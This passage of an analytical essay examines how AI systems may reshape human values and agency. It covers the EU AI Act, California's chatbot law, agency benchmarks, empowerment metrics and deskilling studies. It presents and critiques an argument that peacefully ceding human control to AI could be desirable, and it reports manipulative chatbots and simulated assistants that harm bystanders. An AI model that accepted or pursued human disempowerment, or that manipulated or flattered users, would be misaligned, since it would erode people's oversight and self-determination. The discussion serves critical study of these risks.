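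Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which deals with the burden of changing over. In their example, poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. They conclude that the higher level must be better, and that people who would have refused the treatment in an unpoisoned world were probably biased.

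Someone who opposes any further AI influence on people's tastes can apply the first test by asking whether less influence than today would be better. Many critics of recommender systems would say yes, and anyone who does is not defending the status quo. The test is harder to pass for anyone who wants to preserve exactly the values people hold now. Few people think the values of 1800 were the best possible, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those of 2026 were.

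The test is less useful for choosing which values to have next. People deciding whether to become more intelligent can judge the consequences by values that stay roughly the same, but when their values change, so does the standard for judging the result. Bostrom and Ord also leave open whether some ways of bringing about a good result are wrong, and note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. The test supports letting values change, but not letting an operator choose the direction.

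### The case for giving up control

Some people think that losing control to AI could be good. When Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper on gradual disempowerment on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025, Matthew Barnett asked in the comments whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be desirable from an impartial point of view. He had set out the case three weeks earlier in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025). He condemns violent disempowerment, and he does not count a loss of power as peaceful if AI systems impoverish people or take away all their rights. In the peaceful version, people would keep their property and legal protection while their share of wealth and decision-making fell, eventually to a very low level.

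Duvenaud used the English aristocracy as a warning, but Barnett draws the opposite lesson from it. Many aristocrats stayed rich after industrialization, and most other people became much better off. Advanced AI systems might also have preferences that matter morally. Parents let their children grow up, gain power and pursue their own goals, and Barnett sees no reason to refuse the same to an AI with a comparable mind just because it is made of silicon. He accepts that caution makes sense at first, and in *A reflection on the posts I have written* he acknowledges that his view is unpopular.

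The practical replies concern whether the peaceful version would stay peaceful. Barnett compared people to pensioners, who live on what they own, and to individuals today, whom the law protects from a far more powerful society. Ian Turner answered that chimpanzees could not have protected their habitat from people by making laws, and that if AI systems earned higher returns on capital, they would eventually own nearly all of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, grants that a future outside human control need not be a disaster, but thinks a good one would be very hard to arrange. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud worried that those running such an economy might not think people deserved good outcomes more than the "interesting, powerful, charismatic beings" competing with them.

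Other replies question whether AI systems would benefit. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that aristocrats lost their share of wealth because other people earned wages, whereas competition between copies could drive an AI's wages down to the cost of running it. Guillaume Corlouer objected that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case giving their preferences moral weight could be a mistake.

Another reader raised the same problem as Nora's case, arguing that developers train AI systems to be somewhat subservient, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the time, would have signed away any legal rights if its developer had asked nicely. An AI's satisfaction with its position may be as weak a guide as Nora's satisfaction with hers. Barnett uses a similar idea to support his own view. He asks readers to imagine parents who engineer a child to exist only to serve them and who correct any other wish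 the child develops, and he expects most people to be horrified. If so, they should also be horrified by an AI system that does this to people.

Barnett's argument is good against the assumption that only human interests count, but weaker as a reason to accept the loss of human control. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences. Without some condition on how preferences arise, a population reshaped to want little would count as a success under this view. People could share power with other minds, as parents do with grown children, and still have a say in what they become.

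### Conditions for one person and for a people

A change in what someone wants is easiest to defend when they agreed to it beforehand and knew roughly what it would do, as a patient agrees to therapy. But nobody can agree in advance to every influence, and small children cannot agree at all. In such cases, the person should at least still hold the preference after learning how it arose. A thorough enough influence can ensure that they do, so people must also remain able to question the change, have the skills to live another way, and have contact with others who have not been influenced by the same source. Someone outside that influence also needs the power to stop it.

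Nora is still content after reading the record, but her contentment fails the other conditions. Suppose instead that she had chosen the system's care at 40, as some people choose a convent, after a trial year and with friends who kept visiting and a home to return to. She might have ended up just as dependent and content. Some philosophers would still deny that she was autonomous, because others would control so much of her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this view would limit autonomy to ways of life that the theorist approves of. The warning is convincing as long as she can still leave, and in that case her contentment is as much her own as a nun's.

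Collective decisions need further conditions, because a majority can approve of a change for the same reason that Nora does. Suppose that 60 percent of voters oppose letting a widely used AI system make some public decision, and that daily contact with the system wins over 3 percent of the remaining opponents each year. After six years, opponents make up just under half of voters, even if nobody has offered a new argument. A vote held then would partly measure the system's influence. People therefore need to vote before the change as well as after it, and to hear from places that did not adopt it.

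Even an early and well-informed vote binds people who did not agree to it, including those who voted against the change and those not yet born. Nobody can ask the unborn what they would like to want, and whatever the present generation does will influence their answer. But the present generation can leave them able to decide differently, which requires rules they can repeal and some people who still live in other ways.

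## Rules and designs meant to protect self-determination

Some existing protections could help a generation leave its successors able to decide differently. Legislators have banned certain kinds of manipulation, AI companies have written rules for their models, and researchers are designing systems that keep people's options open. Nearly all of these protections address how people are shaped during their lives, and none would stop most parents from accepting the same default ranking of embryos. They differ in who can remove them and in whether they still work after people's wishes change.

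### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI practices that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It also bans those that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

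According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the Act bans a manipulative technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

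Both bans can apply even if no one intended the manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns to manipulate because training on human feedback rewards it, as happened with the simulated therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use. They also mention companion apps that make users emotionally dependent, and note that psychological harm can build up over time. A company may avoid liability if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

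The largest gap concerns small effects on many people. The European Commission considers how many people a system harms, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be material and significant. In the experiment on X, switching on the ranked feed moved political attitudes by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. Suppose trust in elections follows a bell curve, and 1 percent of people trust them so little that they would reject any result they disliked. If a system lowers everyone's trust by the same amount, that share rises to about 1.4 percent. In a country of 50 million adults, that is more than 180,000 more people, yet the system may not have significantly harmed any single user.

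The guidelines also exempt lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people judge the information for themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the threshold for the bans high and partly subjective. It notes that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm in the legal sense.

The bans could still work after people's wishes have shifted, because authorities can investigate without waiting for a complaint. But the authorities would struggle to prove harm to someone as healthy and contented as Nora. An operator cannot remove the bans, though the EU's legislators can. The Commission can also change how it interprets them, and it already recommends a narrow reading because the fines are high.

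### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

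California's chatbot law addresses emergencies and confusion about whether a chatbot is human more than it addresses gradual dependence. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery still influenced people who knew the advice came from an AI. The law's reminder comes after three hours of continuous use, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening never gets it. An early version would have made operators prevent unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Contented users are unlikely to sue, although a worried parent might. The state legislature can repeal the law, and Congress could override it.

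### What companies ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. It also asks Claude not to encourage people to rely on it unless they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells a model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, not to flatter them, and to support their ties with other people.

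These rules go further than the laws because they apply even when nobody can prove harm. But if she reflected on it, Nora would endorse her reliance. The disclosure test is stronger because it applies while the influence is happening, when she might still object. Either company can change its rules at any time, and a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

### Testing whether chatbots support agency

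*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour. One language model wrote 500 messages for each kind, and another scored the replies. None of the 25 is among today's leading models.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
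| Avoiding value manipulation | Helping users act on an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs them money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false statement that the user did not ask about | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user, even when asked to make it | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
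| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to act as the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but had the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 percent. They averaged 59.5 percent on deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8 percent for xAI's models. Scores could also fall sharply between versions. Three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 percent. A company can therefore weaken such a protection with an update, perhaps unintentionally, and users may never know they had it.

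People disagree about which replies support agency. The scoring model's scores matched the average of several human raters' scores moderately well, and more closely than individual raters' scores matched one another. Some users may also reasonably want a quick guess instead of a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore advise developers against treating the scores as targets. Each test consists of a single message, so it cannot detect influence that builds up over months.

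### Why following intentions is not enough

Many AI safety researchers define a safe system as one that does what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this is not enough, because AI systems also affect what people intend and can gain by doing so, even without any desire for power. They propose that developers protect long-term human agency as a separate goal, even at some economic cost.

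Some researchers doubt that people would notice a loss of agency, because people can feel in control when they are not. In their simulations, AI systems that were truthful and did not coerce anyone could still change people's values drastically, even when other influences were 10 to 100 times stronger.

A weak influence can outweigh stronger ones if it always pushes in the same direction, as in the selection of maize. In an invented example, friends, news and moods push someone's taste up or down by one point a day at random, while a recommender pushes it up by 0.05 points every day. Over n days, the random pushes mostly cancel and typically leave a change of about √n points, while the recommender adds 0.05n. The two are equal after 400 days, at 20 points each. After 1,600 days, the recommender has added 80 points, twice the typical change from everything else.

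Mitelut and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on how much AI systems may influence values. They also want to shift more of the judging of whether agency is declining from people to AI systems, because people may be unable to foresee the effects. This is the riskiest part of the proposal, because people who cannot tell whether they are losing agency also cannot check an AI system's judgment that they are not.

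### Rewarding systems for keeping options open

One way to make agency a goal for a machine is to reward it for increasing how much people can affect what happens next. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues defined a measure of this, which they called empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the person's action and S′ is the resulting situation. The mutual information, I, measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results.

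For example, someone in a room with four unlocked doors to different places has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of empowerment. If an assistant locks two of the doors, 1 bit remains. If every door leads to a random place, empowerment is zero however many places there are, because the person's choice of door doesn't affect where they end up.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment depends on the situation and the available actions, not on how anyone behaves. The formula also leaves out what the person wants, so a system cannot raise its score merely by changing their wishes, which is an advantage over counting clicks. Practical systems often use a simpler version based on what people do, which loses part of this advantage because wishes affect behaviour.

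*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. Such assistants often write a long block of code based on one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The researchers trained theirs to write only the predictable next part of a program and to stop where several continuations were plausible, so the programmer could choose.

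In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a standard one. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and later deleted 26 percent less of the code they had accepted. The result is promising, but the study was small and looked at convenience and control during a task. It did not test whether programmers kept their skills, which might fade if they stopped writing the routine parts.

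### Options that matter

Empowerment counts trivial choices as much as important ones. A choice among 1,024 wallpapers is worth 10 bits, while a choice among eight careers is worth only 3. Raz's man in the pit, who has only trivial choices, would score well if he had enough of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer to give people broad influence over things irrelevant to their goals, even when it could instead let them attain every goal they might hold.

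Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure whether people could attain a wide range of possible goals. With the setting they recommend, a person's power is

I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … )

where each C is the probability that the person would attain one of the goals if they pursued it, reduced somewhat for delay. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably.

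Suppose, ignoring delay, that the list for Nora has nine goals, one of which is living in the system's care. She can be sure of attaining that one at any age. At 40 she has a 90 percent chance of attaining each of the other eight, such as running a choir, so her power is log₂ (1 + 8 × 0.81), or 2.9 bits. At 50 she is out of practice and each of those chances is 30 percent, so her power is log₂ (1 + 8 × 0.09), or 0.8 bits. The measure falls as she loses these abilities, even though she is content and the choirs still exist.

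The result depends on who writes the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing it from the general human goals that language models have learned, so that a system does not have to guess what each person wants. But if a whole population came to want less, newer models trained on its writing might supply a shorter list. A fixed list would avoid this but could leave out goals that people have not yet discovered.

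Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, cautiously judged that gently increasing a measure of long-term human power might be safer than pursuing people's preferences directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to use records of people's interactions with a deployed system to monitor how much power its users retain. They do not claim that any measure they studied is a safe objective by itself. An outside auditor could use such a measure as a warning even if nobody trained a system to maximize it.

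### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that gives its user more options can leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a 25-square grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether these assistants left the bystander less empowered than an assistant that acted at random did.

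This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Some assistants blocked the bystander's path with boxes or stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

The objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three turns. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 percent of layouts, compared with 27 percent for those that maximized the user's empowerment. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the others already assumed the bystander would move at random.

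Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the change improved the bystander's position in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their goals significantly less often. These results show that a user's approval is poor evidence of an assistant's effect on other people, though small simulated worlds cannot show how often real assistants harm bystanders.

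Heitzig and Potham would give more weight to people with less power. In one version of their formula, total power is

P = −log₂ (2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂ + … )

If one person has 3 bits of power and another has 1, P is about 0.7. If both have 2 bits, P is 1, so a system gains by sharing the same number of bits more equally. How strongly to favour equality and whom to include are political decisions. A company that sells assistants to individual users has little commercial reason to include bystanders unless the law requires it.

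### Skills that fade with help

People can make little use of an option if they have lost the skill it requires. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients examined without AI.

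The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. Doctors also found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the patients they examined with AI in the second period, lower than the rate before AI arrived. That suggests a change in workload or patients explains at least part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so some doctors may have become less attentive without losing skill.

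Other evidence suggests that AI help can weaken people's unaided performance. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites a study in which students reviewed one another's work with AI prompts. When the prompts stopped, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. In another experiment, people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it, and their own opinions tended to shift toward the assistant's position. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, compared with 30 percent when it did not.

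The paper argues that a change in values is harder to repair than a lost skill, because people may not notice the change and may resist reversing it. It also accepts that some losses of skill are harmless. Few people need to do long division by hand, and calculators rarely fail without anyone noticing. AI systems fail more often and less visibly, so people who rely on them need enough skill to recognize a mistake.

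Buijsman and colleagues propose several ways to keep that skill:

- The system warns users when a case is unlike those in its training data.
- People and AI do separate work, so that people are not reduced to correcting the AI.
- Professionals regularly do the whole task without AI, as pilots practise for emergencies.
- The design adds "positive friction", such as a pause that prompts users to reflect before they accept a suggestion.

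The evidence is strongest for having people and AI systems work separately. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and the woman had further tests if either found something suspicious. This arrangement detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept using the same skills as before. By contrast, consultants who started from an AI's first draft did 23 percent worse at solving problems than those who did the writing themselves. Researchers have not yet established how well warnings, practice without AI and positive friction work.

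They also suggest that AI systems adapt to each user's values, so that a system doesn't pull users towards its own. That could protect people whose values are rare in the training data, but a system that adapted too closely could keep people from changing, as Charlie's therapy chatbot did.

### Practice, comparison groups and ways out

The table compares practice without AI with three broader protections.

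| Protection | Does it work if wishes have already shifted? | Who can remove it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Yes, if it is compulsory | Employers or professional bodies | Slower or worse work during practice |
| A group that uses AI little | Yes, if the group has not shifted too | Its members, by taking up AI | Members miss the benefits of AI |
| A variety of providers | Only if they influence people differently | Companies, by merging or imitating one another | Duplicated work and more companies to inspect |
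| A right to leave | Rarely, because contented people stay | Legislators, or companies that make leaving difficult | Keeping alternatives open for a few users |

Practising without AI can cause doctors to miss more adenomas than it helps them find. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30 percent of patients when they use AI and 26 percent when they don't, but would find them in only 20 percent without AI if they stopped practising. If they examine one patient in ten without AI for practice, they miss adenomas in 4 more patients per 1,000. If the AI is unavailable for 5 percent of examinations, the practice lets them find adenomas in 3 more patients per 1,000. Practice would then be worthwhile only if it also helped doctors catch enough of the AI's mistakes to make up the difference. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid most of the missed adenomas.

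Researchers can detect changes that people do not notice in themselves by comparing AI users with people who do not use AI. The comparison group need not be large, since about 1,100 people in each group give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. However, people who choose to avoid AI probably already differ from other people, and few would agree to be randomly assigned to use or avoid it for years. People in the comparison group would also pick up habits from those around them, as podcast speakers may have picked up words ChatGPT often uses without using it themselves, so the comparison would underestimate the change.

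A choice of AI providers gives people little protection if all the providers train on users' approval, because their chatbots may all learn to flatter. Competition could make this worse, since users can switch to whichever chatbot pleases them most. Variety would help more if some providers answered to schools, patients' groups or public bodies and did not depend on users' ratings or the time users spend chatting.

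A right to leave works best for people who are already dissatisfied. Laws could make leaving easier by letting people take their records and contacts to another service, but someone like Nora would not want to leave. A scheduled break does not depend on her wanting to. For example, a contract for an AI system that manages much of a person's life could end every few years and be renewable only after a month without the system. This would annoy the many people who have good reasons to continue, and anyone who needs AI for medical care or communication would need an exemption. People would also need to adopt such a rule early, because a population as contented as Nora would probably vote to repeal it.
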